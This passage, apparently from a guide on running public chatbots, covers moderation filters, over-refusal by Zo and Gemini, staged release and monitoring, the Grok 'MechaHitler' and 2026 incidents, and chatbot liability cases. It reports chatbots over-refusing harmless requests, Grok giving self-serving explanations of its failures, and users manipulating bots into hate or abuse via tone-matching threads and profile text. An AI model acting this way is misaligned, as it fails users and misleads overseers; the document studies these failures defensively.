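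The two filters that Xu and colleagues tested were much closer to independent. The abuse filter let through 28% of the unacceptable replies, and the subject filter let through 59%. If the filters were fully independent, 7.6% of replies would be unacceptable with both in use, and the measured figure was 7.8%. This is probably because one filter looked for abuse and the other for subjects such as politics and religion. However, the test used fixed conversations, and an attacker who adapts would look for wording that gets past both filters.

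Filters bought from two different suppliers may still make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found two models, from companies with no publicly stated link, that gave the same wrong answer to 99.87% of the questions both got wrong. More accurate models shared more errors. The models were answering test questions rather than moderating content, but many modern filters are also language models.

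False alarms also accumulate, because a message has to pass every filter. If two filters each wrongly block 4% of harmless messages, together they block 4% if they make the same mistakes and 7.8% if their mistakes are independent. Ideally, the filters would wrongly block the same harmless messages but miss different harmful ones. Alotaibi and Ahmed put seven safeguards around an older model. They calculated from the safeguards' separate error rates that the combination would refuse 60% of harmless test prompts, but it refused 83%.

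Using the same model to check both prompts and replies adds little protection. Cognetti and Krishnamachari also had Jev check replies to prompts that it had found borderline. This second check reduced the share of harmful prompts answered from 6.5% to 5.6%, but raised the share of harmless prompts refused from 1.6% to 4.0%. Jev read each reply without the user's message, so it could not recognise a reply that was offensive only in context.

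### Zo and the cost of avoiding whole subjects

After Tay, Microsoft released another chatbot, Zo, in December 2016. Zo would discuss Christianity but not the Middle East, the Quran or the Torah. It refused to engage with a user who mentioned a pleasant holiday in the Middle East, just as it did with one who made a bigoted remark. Critics reasonably saw this as itself a bias, because Zo treated two religions as too offensive to mention.

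Zo still produced offensive remarks. In 2017, during a conversation about healthcare, it told a reporter that the Quran was violent. Accounts of its refusals date mostly from the following year, so Microsoft may have tightened the blocking in between. But Zo also cursed women in reply to a sexist remark about work, and a list of forbidden subjects can't prevent that kind of failure because no company can forbid the subject of women.

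In tests by Xu and colleagues, preventing BlenderBot from using any word on a list cut the share of toxic replies only from 10% to 9.1% with one list and 7.9% with another. The model still produced offensive replies made up of inoffensive words.

Current filters make Zo's two errors in subtler ways. *Lost in Moderation* (2025) found that commercial moderation services rely too heavily on words that name social groups. They blocked harmless text that mentioned a group, including replies that opposed hate speech, and missed hateful text that contained no such words. In *Safety-Flag*, Hu (2026) gives an example of each error from current models. Two models flagged a person's account of coming out to their parents, which the person described as hard but freeing. Another model passed a statement that disabled children should be kept out of public schools.

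Over-blocking therefore most harms the people the filter should protect. It can also hide an emergency. If a customer tells the kitchen shop's bot that her pressure cooker nearly blew up and killed her, a crude filter would block an urgent safety report.

### Gemini's images of people

An attempt to avoid offence can itself offend, as Google found in February 2024. About three weeks earlier, it had added an image generator to its Gemini chatbot. According to TRT World, users posted the tool's pictures of a Black woman as an American founding father, and of Black and Asian people as German soldiers of the Nazi era. Google then stopped the tool from making any images of people.

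Prabhakar Raghavan, the Google executive in charge, wrote that some of the tool's results were "inaccurate or even offensive". He explained that the company had tuned it to avoid faults of earlier image generators, which often showed light-skinned men whatever the request. A varied mix makes sense for a request for football players, but not for one about a particular historical group. Raghavan accepted that users who ask for a specific ethnicity or setting should get it.

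The correction for one stereotype had become a rule that applied everywhere. Testers who asked only for doctors and footballers would have seen an improvement. To find the fault, they needed to try prompts for which variety was wrong, such as a medieval king or a family in a named country. Google's remedy was also severe over-blocking, since it took away harmless pictures of people along with the bad ones. It was still a sensible emergency measure, because Google couldn't yet tell which prompts would go wrong.

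### How often current systems over-refuse

*Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) sent 7,664 prompts, most of them harmless, to six leading models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5. It reports that the models answer nearly everything in the classic tests for over-refusal. But it counted blocks by the providers' own filters separately, so a chatbot's users may meet refusals that the model's score leaves out.

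Filters vary widely in how much harmless text they flag and how much harmful text they miss. Hu tested general-purpose models as moderators on about 1,400 passages, half of them harmful. Llama-3.1-8B flagged 85% of the harmless passages. OLMo-2-7B flagged only 10% of them but missed 54% of the harmful ones. OpenAI's newer gpt-5.4-mini wrongly flagged 9.7% and missed 19.4%. Models built as filters raised fewer false alarms than the general models did on average, but one of them, ShieldGemma, missed half the harmful passages, partly because its makers designed it to detect only four kinds of harm. Hu chose difficult passages, so these rates don't predict how well a filter will do on the messages a shop's chatbot handles.

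### One filter for a toy and a writing tool

Suppose one company makes a talking toy for children and another makes a writing tool for adult novelists, and both use Jev. Hu gives a formula for comparing settings:

$$R = (1-\pi)\,\text{FA} + \pi\lambda\,\text{Miss}$$

Here $\pi$ is the share of messages that are harmful, FA is the share of harmless messages the product refuses, and Miss is the share of harmful messages it answers. The company chooses $\lambda$, the number of needless refusals it considers as bad as one harmful answer. The lowest $R$ is best.

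Suppose 1% of messages to each product are harmful. The toy's maker sets $\lambda$ at 1,000, because a single vile reply could distress a child, while a needless change of subject does little harm. The tool's maker sets it at 20, because its users are adults and a refusal interrupts their work. The table applies Cognetti and Krishnamachari's measured rates to 10,000 messages.

| Jev's threshold | Harmful messages answered | Harmless messages refused | $R$ for the toy | $R$ for the writing tool |
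|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 73 | 119 | 7.33 | 0.158 |
| 0.765 | 4.6 | 396 | 0.50 | 0.049 |
| 0.50 | 2.4 | 1,069 | 0.35 | 0.112 |

The toy should use the stricter threshold of 0.50, and the writing tool should use 0.765. Moving from 0.765 to 0.50 prevents about two harmful answers but adds 673 needless refusals, or roughly 300 for each harmful answer prevented. That trade is worthwhile for the toy's maker but not for the writing tool's.

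The result also depends on $\pi$. If only one message in 1,000 were harmful, there would be about 3,000 needless refusals for each harmful answer prevented, and even the toy would do better at 0.765. But children's ordinary chatter would trigger far fewer false alarms than the XSTest prompts, which favours the stricter setting. Each company should measure both rates on its own messages, then check them on messages it didn't use to pick the threshold. When Cognetti and Krishnamachari picked a threshold that refused at most 10% of one set of harmless prompts, it refused 14% of another.

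A chatbot's reply to a blocked question also matters. Jev gave "What is suicide?" a score of 0.59, so the writing tool would answer it and the toy would block it. If the toy then suggested talking about dinosaurs, it would fail a child who might need help. It should instead say that this is an important question to ask a grown-up the child trusts.

Raising the threshold may not help the novelist, because Jev's score is the probability that a text is harmful rather than the severity of the harm. A filter can be almost certain that a villain's swearing is offensive but only fairly sure about a veiled threat to the writer's real neighbour, so a higher threshold would let the threat through and still block the swearing.

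Ding, Li and colleagues (2026), in *FlexGuard*, trained a filter to score severity from 0 to 100 instead. They tested it under a strict rule, forbidding even mildly harmful text, and a loose rule, forbidding only the worst. When they reset each filter's threshold to suit the rule, Qwen3Guard's F1 score on users' messages fell from 83.0 under the strict rule to 67.1 under the loose one, while FlexGuard's fell from 84.0 to 78.3. The scores fell partly because the loose rule counts only half as many test items as harmful, which affects F1. Ding and colleagues also built both the filter and the test, so the test may favour their filter. But a severity score still suits the writing tool better, because its maker could let the villain swear and still block the threat to the neighbour.

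## Releasing, monitoring and withdrawing a chatbot

A company tests its chatbot's filters on messages it already has, but after release people will send messages that nobody thought to test. The release is therefore another test, so a careful company starts with a few users, counts what goes wrong and makes sure it can undo the release.

### Conditions for release

Before testing a new version, the company should write down which results would stop the release. Once the results are in, staff who want to launch can usually find a figure that looks good, as OpenAI did when it released the flattering GPT-4o update despite some testers' doubts. For a chatbot that posts in public, the conditions might be:

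1. On a fixed set of hostile conversations, the new version commits no more serious offences than the current one.
2. It refuses at most 2% of harmless test messages.
3. Staff have rehearsed going back to the current version, and it took less than 15 minutes.
4. A named person, with a deputy for nights and holidays, can switch the chatbot off without asking anyone.

A "new version" here means any change to the weights, the system prompt, the filters, the tools or the software that puts the context together. A single sentence in the system prompt can change the chatbot's replies as much as new weights do, but staff may be tempted to skip the tests for a new prompt because they can write one in a minute.

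Tests before release will still miss rare faults. Suppose the current version produces a seriously offensive reply, such as a threat against a named person, once in 100,000 replies. To rule out a rate of 5 in 100,000 for the new version, people would have to read 60,000 test replies without finding one, which takes about 167 hours at ten seconds each. Only real use produces that many replies every day.

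The first group to get the new version should be a random sample of users, because volunteers tend to be friendlier than the public. If the bot replies in public threads, the company should sample threads rather than users. Otherwise both versions could reply in the same thread, and the new version's replies would become input to the old one. The company should also track an equally large group that still has the old version. If bad publicity attracts trolls, the bot's replies will get worse in both groups. If they get worse only in the first group, the new version is probably the cause.

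### Bing's long conversations

In February 2023 Microsoft opened a chatbot in its search engine, Bing, to a group of early users, some of whom wanted to see it fail. OnMSFT's *Microsoft caps Bing Chats at 50 per day and 5 per session* (2023) describes how researchers and journalists got the chatbot to become "emotional" and reveal internal information. According to Windows Central's *Microsoft raises chat limits on Bing, plans to increase cap even further*, the chatbot sometimes went off topic or gave rude replies in long conversations.

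Users' ratings gave little sign that Bing's chatbot could turn hostile. Search Engine Journal reported that 71% of users gave Bing's AI answers a thumbs-up, and that the trouble came in sessions of 15 or more questions. Few conversations lasted that long. Microsoft's *The new Bing & Edge* put the share with 50 or more messages at about 1%. If all of those and no others had turned hostile, the overall failure rate would still have been only about 1%.

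On 17 February Microsoft limited users to five turns per session and 50 per day, a turn being one question and one reply. After five turns the user had to start a new topic, and the software cleared the context. Microsoft said that very long sessions could "confuse the underlying chat model", but didn't explain how. Earlier hostile replies in the context are a likely reason. With the cap, a hostile reply on the third turn could affect only two more. The cap didn't make the model better at handling a provocative question on the first turn.

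The cap was still a good emergency measure, since most users found their answer within five turns and kept a working product. But many users wanted longer chats back. TipRanks' *Microsoft increasing limits on Bing chat sessions* quotes a post from about four days later, in which Microsoft attributed the cap to "a handful of cases" and raised it to six turns.

Microsoft then raised the session limit to eight turns and added tags that helped the model distinguish the user's words, search results and its own replies, according to gHacks' *Microsoft pumps Bing Chat sessions to 8 turns*. Digital Trends' *Microsoft tests the daily turn limit of Bing Chat once again* (2023) reports that the limit rose to ten turns on 8 March, which a Microsoft executive justified by "steady progress with quality of experience". By the end of the month users had 20 turns, according to Tech Newsday's *Microsoft increases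 Bing Chat's session limit* (2023).

Microsoft raised the turn limit in steps, which was a staged release of a riskier feature. gHacks took the rise to eight turns as a sign that the tags were working. That is possible, but Microsoft was also under pressure from its users to raise the limit. The rate of hostile replies at each conversation length, before and after the tags were introduced, would have been much better evidence.

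### What to count each day

In August 2026 Grok gave some users nonsense while xAI said its services were operational, according to The American Bazaar's *Grok users report nonsensical responses from the chatbot* (2026). Checking that the servers are running doesn't test what the chatbot writes. A company should also count serious offences, blocked messages and complaints each day, with separate figures for long conversations, public threads and each major language.

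Suppose the first group receives 100,000 replies a day, and the new version has raised the rate of serious offences from 1 to 5 per 100,000. The daily count will vary by chance. If offences occur independently and average $\lambda$ a day, the probability of exactly $k$ in one day is

$$P(k) = \frac{e^{-\lambda}\lambda^k}{k!}$$

The company sets an alarm for any day with four or more. The chance of an alarm on a given day, found by adding the probabilities for four, five and so on, is 2% when $\lambda$ is 1 and 73% when it is 5. The table shows what changes over three days.

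| Alarm rule | Chance of a false alarm at the old rate | Chance of an alarm at the new rate |
|---|---|---|
| Four or more on a single day | 2% | 73% |
| Four or more on at least one of three days | 6% | 98% |
| Eight or more in total over three days | 1% | 98% |

The company has about a one in four chance of missing the problem on the first day, but only a one in 50 chance of missing it three days in a row. Checking the three-day total catches the fault just as reliably, with far fewer false alarms, but can take longer. The company could use both rules, pausing the addition of new users after a daily alarm while people read the replies, and withdrawing the version if the three-day total is high. In three days, the faulty version would send about 15 seriously offensive replies. If it were released to all users of a product that sends ten million replies a day, it would send about 1,500 in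 the same period.

These figures assume that the company finds every offence. Reading all 100,000 replies would take 278 hours a day. A classifier that catches 95% of offences and wrongly flags 1% of acceptable replies would leave about 1,000 to read, which would take under three hours. The alarm would still go off on 70% of bad days. If the classifier caught only half the offences, the alarm would go off on 24% of bad days, and the chance of an alarm within three days would fall to 57%. The company could then lower the alarm threshold to three offences a day, so that the alarm would go off on 46% of bad days and about 1% of normal ones.

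Offences aren't fully independent either, because one troll can provoke six in a single conversation. Counting conversations with at least one offence, instead of individual offences, reduces this problem. Some replies are so bad that the company shouldn't wait for a count. If the chatbot praises Hitler to someone who asked about the weather, the person in charge should act on that reply alone.

### Going back or switching off

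The person who can switch the chatbot off should not need permission from the managers who wanted to launch it. That person also needs options short of closing the product, such as stopping public replies but keeping private chats, disabling web search or limiting the length of conversations.

Going back to the previous version is best when the trouble began with a change. The company has to save the system prompt, filter settings and software along with the weights, because old weights with a faulty new prompt may behave just as badly. Going back won't help if attackers have found a trick that also works on the old version. In that case, or if nobody knows the cause, the company should turn off the affected feature until it understands the problem. Microsoft withdrew Tay completely in less than a day, but a company doesn't always need to do that if it can stop a bot from posting publicly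 and still let it answer privately.

### Grok's 16 hours

xAI had a warning two months before Grok's antisemitic posts. On 14 May 2025 someone changed Grok's system prompt without authorisation, and the bot began to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* reports that xAI promised to publish its system prompts, to prevent employees from changing them without review and to set up a team to watch for bad replies around the clock. xAI had blamed an unauthorised change for an incident in February too, according to The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025).

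At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, xAI updated some of the software that prepared posts for Grok. According to a company statement quoted by Engadget, the update accidentally added old instructions to Grok's prompt. By the next day the bot was praising Hitler and calling itself "MechaHitler". eWeek reported that it also insulted Turkey's president, his late mother and the country's founder, Atatürk, and that a Turkish court restricted access to its content.

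xAI said that it noticed the bad replies on the morning of 8 July and that the update was live for 16 hours, which means until about 3 p.m. The bot therefore kept posting for at least three hours after staff knew something was wrong. A person with the authority to switch it off at the first confirmed case could have prevented those hours of posts, and a release to 1% of threads would have prevented most of the rest.

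To find the cause, xAI ran ablation experiments, which remove one part of a system at a time to see whether the fault disappears. These pointed to three instructions. The first was to "tell it like it is" and not be afraid of offending people who are politically correct. The second was to understand the tone, context and language of a post and reflect them in the reply. The third was to reply like a human and keep the conversation engaging. xAI concluded that together these instructions made Grok prioritize engagement over its values and follow earlier posts in a thread instead of refusing.

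After the Grok incident, xAI removed the old code, restructured the system and published the new prompt. It called the incident isolated and blamed the prompt rather than the model, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"*.

The instructions probably set off the posts. xAI named the exact lines, and they fit much of what Grok did. The "hostile" label that Xu and colleagues tested had a similar effect, and outside researchers have found Grok copying the tone of abusive users on other occasions.

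But the instructions probably weren't the only cause. They mention neither Jews nor Hitler, so the antisemitism must have come from the model or from users. Engadget noted that some of the Nazi references came without prompting. The rule about matching tone can't explain those, though the line about giving offence might. If Grok had run on these instructions before, as xAI's word "deprecated" suggests, something else must have changed for them to have such an effect in July. Musk had announced an improved Grok days earlier.

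xAI also had an interest in blaming a few lines it could delete, and its statement gives no figures from the experiments. It is hard to call an episode isolated when it is the third in about five months that the company has traced to the prompt. A few days later Willison found that Grok looked up Musk's own posts before answering controversial questions, according to Techdirt's *Twitter Is Dead, X Is Elon's Personal Propaganda Platform* (2025), so more than three lines was shaping its opinions. Researchers could test xAI's explanation by giving the same instructions and the same extremist thread to several companies' models. If only Grok praised Hitler, its training would share the blame.

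### Testing the prompt that reaches the model

In May xAI promised a review to stop employees from editing the prompt on their own. In July the instructions came through a software update, which such a review can easily miss. A company should therefore check the complete prompt just before the model receives it. The software can compute a short code from that text, compare it with the approved version's, and refuse to reply if the two differ.

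Any approved change should then go through the same tests as new weights. Single questions from polite testers wouldn't have revealed the fault in Grok's instructions, because the bot would have matched their polite tone. The test set should include whole threads in which other people have already posted abuse, with an innocent question at the end. It should also include the same threads without the abuse, so that testers can measure its effect. After these tests, the company can try the new prompt on a small share of threads, with the same alarms as before.

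### How a public thread resembles learning

Grok's weights did not have to change for users' hatred to affect what it wrote to others. Let $h_{t-1}$ be a thread so far, $u_t$ a person's new post and $s$ the system prompt. The model writes a reply $r_t$ with probability

$$M_\theta(r_t \mid s, h_{t-1}, u_t)$$

and the thread becomes $h_t = (h_{t-1}, u_t, r_t)$. The weights $\theta$ stay fixed, but the thread grows, much as a chatbot's memory does. If the system prompt tells the model to match the tone of the thread, an extremist's post makes the reply more extreme. That reply is then part of the thread when somebody else asks a question. To this second person, the bot seems to have learned hatred from the first.

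Migliarini, Ercevik and colleagues (2026) studied this kind of conversation in *@GrokSet*, using 1,098,394 posts from 182,707 public threads that involved Grok between March and early October 2025. The classifier Detoxify flagged 366 of Grok's replies, or 0.09%, as toxic. People who read the flagged replies found that Grok had rarely become abusive unprompted. Some users had asked it to play a character. One, for example, wanted a politician's message about deadly floods in the style of the rapper Snoop Dogg, with curses. In other cases Grok copied the user's tone. After one user swore at it, Grok gave a correct but foul-mouthed explanation of why a dead animal's feet move in boiling water.

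Most of the flagged replies were obscene or mildly insulting, and Detoxify found no threats or attacks on people's identity. These results must be incomplete, because the period includes 8 July. Migliarini and colleagues warn that X may have deleted the worst posts before they could collect them, so their rate of 0.09% is a lower bound. They also sampled only about 150 conversations every six hours that month, which would give about 400 from the whole incident. The rate is still useful for setting alarms. It amounts to 90 flagged replies per 100,000, so a company that counted every curse could miss a rise in serious offences from one to five per 100,000.

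Posts in a thread normally influence a chatbot only within that thread, whereas the effect of retraining persists. The posts can also influence its answers elsewhere if it searches the network and reads them. If the company later trains on the thread, the chatbot learns from it in the full sense.

The company can give the model only the question and the post it refers to, rather than the whole thread. It can keep the bot out of threads in which a filter has flagged several posts, but then the bot couldn't correct hateful claims there. A limit on replies per thread, like Bing's limit on turns, would stop trolls from spending hours trying to manipulate the bot.

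### Grok's offensive posts in 2026

In March 2026, Grok again published abuse when users asked it for "vulgar" posts about football clubs and told it not to hold back. It mocked the Hillsborough disaster, which killed 97 Liverpool supporters; the 1958 Munich air disaster, which killed eight Manchester United players; and the death of the Liverpool striker Diogo Jota. *Hillsborough survivors 'appalled' by Grok AI posts* reports that Grok repeated lies about the causes of Hillsborough that official inquiries had debunked.

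Manchester United and Liverpool both complained about Grok's posts on fatal football disasters, according to Sky Sports' *Grok posts about fatal football disasters 'sickening', says government*. Business Standard's *Elon Musk's X probes offensive posts by xAI's Grok chatbot* (2026) carried a report that X was investigating racist and offensive posts by the chatbot. X removed some of the football posts, but others were still visible on 9 March, according to Inside World Football's *Grok's offensive Man Utd and Liverpool posts condemned*.

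These posts can be explained without a faulty update, so returning to an older version might not have prevented them. xAI needed a rule against the chatbot publicly abusing other people, even when a user asks it to.

In August users put abusive statements in their profiles and asked Grok to repeat them. It posted a false claim that Musk had committed a crime and a call to assassinate him. People usually attribute Tay's worst tweets, ten years earlier, to a very similar trick. X quickly deleted the posts and banned some accounts, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's Grok Blames 'Prompt-Injection Glitch' After Falsely Accusing Creator*. A filter on the bot's replies would be a better defence, provided that it blocks threats even when the bot is repeating someone else's words.

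After both incidents, Grok's own account gave explanations. In March it told users that it had written the posts "strictly because users prompted me explicitly for vulgar roasts", according to Goal's *'Sickening'*, and denied starting any harm. In August it blamed a "prompt-injection glitch", and IBTimes UK found no formal statement from xAI. A model generates an explanation in the same way as any other reply. Unless the software gives it the logs, it has no record of what went wrong, even if its explanation sounds plausible, as both of these do. A public explanation therefore needs to be written by a person who has read the logs.

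### Reporting an incident

People who don't use the chatbot need a way to report it, because its output may insult them. The families of those who died at Hillsborough, for example, had no reason to have a Grok account. A short public form with a field for a link or screenshot is enough. Staff can then rank reports by how serious the harm is, so that they handle a threat against a named person before 50 complaints about swearing.

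For each serious incident, staff should save the reply, the full context, the version number, and the times when the reply appeared, when someone noticed it and when someone acted. They should do this before deleting the post. Without the context they can't reproduce the fault or test whether a repair works.

The public account should be based on these records. xAI's statement of July 2025 is a fairly good model because it gave times, quoted the faulty instructions and described the repair. A fuller account would include how many offensive replies the bot published, how many people saw them, and why the tests and the monitoring team didn't prevent them. If the company doesn't yet know the cause, it should say so and give a date for its next report.

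The company should directly contact anyone the chatbot has named, ideally before issuing a general statement. The message can be short. The company might tell the councillor whom a chatbot insulted for being Muslim that the bot published an insult about her at 2 p.m., that about 4,000 people saw it before staff removed it at 5 p.m., and that the company is sorry. The message shouldn't repeat the insult, but it should include the name and number of an employee who can send her a copy. If the bot also made a false claim about her, the company should state plainly that the claim is false. After an attack on a larger group, such as survivors of a disaster, the company can contact an organisation that represents them. Telling any of these people that a user asked for the insult doesn't help them.

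### Why deleting posts is not enough

An offensive post is worth deleting quickly, because deletion stops new readers from finding it and removes it from the thread, where the bot might otherwise copy its tone. In October 2026, Britain's media regulator, Ofcom, was still concerned about how well X removed illegal hate content, although the platform had become faster, according to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026). But screenshots survive after a post is deleted, as they did with Grok's posts in August.

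Deleting a chatbot's offensive posts also leaves their cause in place. When xAI began deleting Grok's antisemitic posts in July 2025, the deletions alone couldn't stop the bot from writing more, because the instructions behind the posts were in its prompt.

Deleting a post doesn't undo training on it either. Suppose a company retrains its chatbot on Monday with an abusive thread and deletes the thread on Tuesday. The chatbot is still more likely to produce abusive replies, because Monday's training changed its weights and deleting the thread doesn't change them back. As with poisoned chat logs, the company has to restore the earlier weights and retrain without the thread. Before the first group of users gets the new version, the company should test it with the messages that drew the abuse and reworded versions of them.

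## Who answers in law for what a chatbot says

If the kitchen shop's bot promises a refund that the refund program has refused, the customer has to sue the shop, because a chatbot isn't a person in law and owns nothing. His chances depend on the kind of harm he claims. Courts have ruled on a wrong promise about air fares and on a false accusation against a radio host. Most of the larger cases, over deaths, sexualised images and children's data, are at an early stage, and the plaintiffs' allegations are still unproven.

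### A wrong promise to a customer

The best-known ruling on a chatbot's promise is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot replied that customers who had already travelled could apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but it linked to a page that ruled out applications after the trip. Moffatt bought full-price tickets and applied in time, but Air Canada refused to pay the difference.

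The tribunal applied the law of negligent misrepresentation. The customer must show that the company owed a duty of care and carelessly made an untrue or misleading statement, and that the customer lost money by reasonably relying on it. Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, called this "a remarkable submission", because the chatbot was part of the airline's website. He saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of a website against another. He ordered Air Canada to pay C$812.02, of which C$650.88 was for the fares and the rest was for interest and fees.

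Other courts don't have to follow a small-claims tribunal's decision, and Air Canada defended itself badly. It relied on contract terms without producing them and gave no information about how its chatbot worked. A company that could produce its terms and show how it tested its chatbot might do better, but it would still have to explain why a customer should distrust the company's own website.

The kitchen shop could use the reliance requirement to help decide which promises to honour. If a customer buys a kettle because the bot said she could return it within 60 days, and the real limit is 30, she has relied on the statement and may lose money. A customer who already owned the kettle when he asked has probably lost nothing by believing the bot, though he might have some other claim. Someone who spent an hour manipulating the bot into offering him a free kettle could hardly claim reasonable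 reliance on the offer.

### A false accusation against a named person

The journalist Frederick Riehl asked ChatGPT to summarise a legal complaint. ChatGPT wrote that the complaint accused Mark Walters, a radio host who campaigns for gun rights, of embezzling money from a gun-rights organisation. The complaint had nothing to do with Walters, and he sued OpenAI in Georgia in 2023. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Beats Defamation Lawsuit Over ChatGPT Hallucination* (2025) describes his suit as apparently the first for defamation over a chatbot's output.

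Defamation broadly means communicating to someone else a false statement of fact that damages a person's reputation. Judge Tracie Cason ruled for OpenAI without a trial on 19 May 2025. According to Covington (2025), her first ground was how a reasonable reader in the position of Riehl, the journalist, would have understood the text. She wrote that ChatGPT had "repeatedly warned" Riehl that it could be inaccurate, according to MLex's *US judge hands win to OpenAI, finding Georgia radio host wasn't defamed* (2025), and Loeb (2025) notes that Riehl admitted he hadn't believed the accusation. OpenAI's law firm, Gibson Dunn, says she also accepted its arguments that OpenAI was not even negligent and that Walters could not recover damages.

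Much of this reasoning depends on there being only one reader, and a sceptical one. If a chatbot falsely accuses a councillor of theft in a public thread, thousands of people may read it without seeing any warning, and some will believe it. The company would also find it harder to deny fault if the councillor had already reported the falsehood and the chatbot kept repeating it. Defamation law would probably not help her against a crude insult, because an insult usually makes no factual claim that a court could find false. Later cases have done little to resolve these points. Meta, for example, settled a suit by the activist Robby Starbuck in August 2025, before any court had ruled on whether its chatbot had defamed him.

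### Injury to a user

Megan Garcia sued Google and Character Technologies, the company behind the companion service Character.AI, after her 14-year-old son died by suicide in February 2024. He had formed a long emotional attachment to one of the service's chatbot characters, according to the software firm SoftwareSeni. Character Technologies argued that the First Amendment's protection of free speech covered its chatbot's output. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) reports that the judge rejected this argument and let most of the claims proceed.

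The judge also treated Character.AI as a product for Garcia's claims about defects in the app. Under US law, the maker of a product can be liable if an unsafe design injures someone. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Design Obligation or Third-Party Liability?* explains that plaintiffs who call a chatbot a defective product can avoid defenses based on both the First Amendment and Section 230, the US law that protects websites from liability for users' posts.

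The judge had decided only that the case could continue. The companies settled Garcia's case and four related ones in January 2026, according to AWKO Law's *When the Chatbot Becomes the Defendant*, so no court decided whether the chatbot had caused the death. The companies promised new safety features for minors.

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in August 2025 after their 16-year-old son, Adam, died by suicide. They allege that ChatGPT isolated him from his family and validated his self-destructive thoughts. According to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025), OpenAI responded that ChatGPT did not cause Adam's death, that it told him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had had suicidal thoughts for years before using it. OpenAI also blamed his "misuse" of the product.

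OpenAI can cite the 100 referrals as evidence that its safeguards worked, while the parents can ask why ChatGPT kept the conversation going after responding to signs of danger 100 times. To answer that question, the court will need to read what ChatGPT wrote between the referrals.

In February 2026 a San Francisco judge agreed to coordinate 12 suits against OpenAI and paused them until a trial judge could take over, according to MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026). The plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT reinforced delusions, endorsed suicidal thoughts and gave people information about how to harm themselves, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). Their lawyers say in Tech Justice Law Project's *Case Update* that the cases all allege that GPT-4o was a defective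 product. OpenAI made this model too flattering in April 2025. The judge coordinated the cases because they raise common questions, without ruling on whether the allegations are true.

OpenAI disputes that ChatGPT is a product. *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime* (Field, 2026) reports that the company made this argument in a Florida federal court against three suits over a 2025 shooting at Florida State University. OpenAI also argued that chatbots aren't liable when a criminal uses factual information. The victims' families and survivors amended their claims, and by 25 November OpenAI had asked the court to dismiss the amended claims too. The ruling on Character.AI doesn't bind the Florida court, which could decide either way.

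In another suit, James Gates alleges that ChatGPT helped his wife plan to poison him. According to Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides*, prosecutors charged her with attempted murder but dropped the case in April 2026 for lack of evidence. Gates may still win, since civil courts require less proof than criminal ones, but he will have to show what ChatGPT wrote and what his wife did with it.

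On 14 October 2026, eight state attorneys general announced separate suits against OpenAI, and Florida had filed one in June. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the states mainly accuse OpenAI of making unfounded safety claims while its products were harmful. The states also cite sycophancy as evidence that OpenAI manipulates users to keep them engaged. It may be easier to prove that OpenAI described its product dishonestly than that ChatGPT caused a particular death.

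### Whether US immunity covers a model's own words

Section 230, a 1996 law quoted in Mondaq's *Can An Algorithm Commit A Tort?*, stops courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information from "another information content provider". X is therefore protected when a user posts a lie, because the user is the other provider. To get the same protection for a lie Grok writes, its owner has to argue that the words came from somebody else.

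Jess Miers, a lawyer at the industry group Chamber of Progress, argues that users should be liable for a chatbot's output. GZERO Media quotes her view that the output depends "entirely upon whatever query or instructions its users may provide". Chris Cox, who co-wrote Section 230 as a congressman, disagrees. He told the Washington Post, in remarks that Reason quotes, that a provider has immunity only if it did not contribute to creating the content. The law professor Eugene Volokh argues that immunity for a chatbot's libels would leave the victim with nobody to sue.

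Miers's argument that output depends entirely on users is strongest when a chatbot repeats a user's own text, as Grok did in August 2026 with abusive statements that people had put in their profiles. It is weak when someone asks an innocent question and gets an insult that no user typed. It is also hard to defend when the company specifies the model's tone in a system prompt.

The closest ruling concerns advertising. Investors who lost money in a share scam sued Meta, alleging that its advertising tool had generated some of the false text and images in the scammers' ads. *Section 230 Doesn’t Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy* (2026), on Eric Goldman's blog, reports that a federal judge in California refused in March 2026 to dismiss the case, *Bouck v. Meta*, under Section 230. The judge wrote that the scammers had inspired the language but that it was "still the creation of Meta".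 On the same day, he accepted the Section 230 defence in *Suddeth v. Meta*, where the plaintiffs complained only that Meta's algorithms had spread the scammers' ads.

The investors in *Bouck* still lost. In June the judge held that if Meta had helped write the false statements, their suit amounted to a securities fraud claim, which a federal statute barred them from bringing under state law. Other plaintiffs could face a similar problem, since the facts that defeat immunity may also change which law applies.

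*Bouck* supports Cox's reading, but it was an early ruling by one trial judge about an advertising tool, based on what the investors alleged. *The Pipe, Not the Posts* (2026), an August review by the law firm Crowell & Moring, still treats the question as open. It notes that another ruling let X keep its protection when it used AI to moderate posts, so using a filter to remove users' abuse is legally safer than using a model to write replies.

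Fortune (2025) reports that Character.AI did not raise Section 230 in its defence. The Institute for Security and Technology suggests that defendants avoid the argument because they don't want to risk an adverse ruling when they can win on other grounds. The defence may also have become less useful in August 2026, when a federal appeals court ruled that Section 230 is a defence against liability and not an immunity from being sued. Techdirt objects that the law's main benefit was to end baseless cases early. A company that eventually wins could now still have to pay for a long case.

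### Illegal content and Grok's images

Some offensive text is legal in one country and illegal in another. US law protects most insults to politicians, but a Turkish court restricted Grok for insulting the country's president. Sexual images of children are illegal almost everywhere, so the recent cases against Grok's owner are a clearer test of enforcement than its offensive posts.

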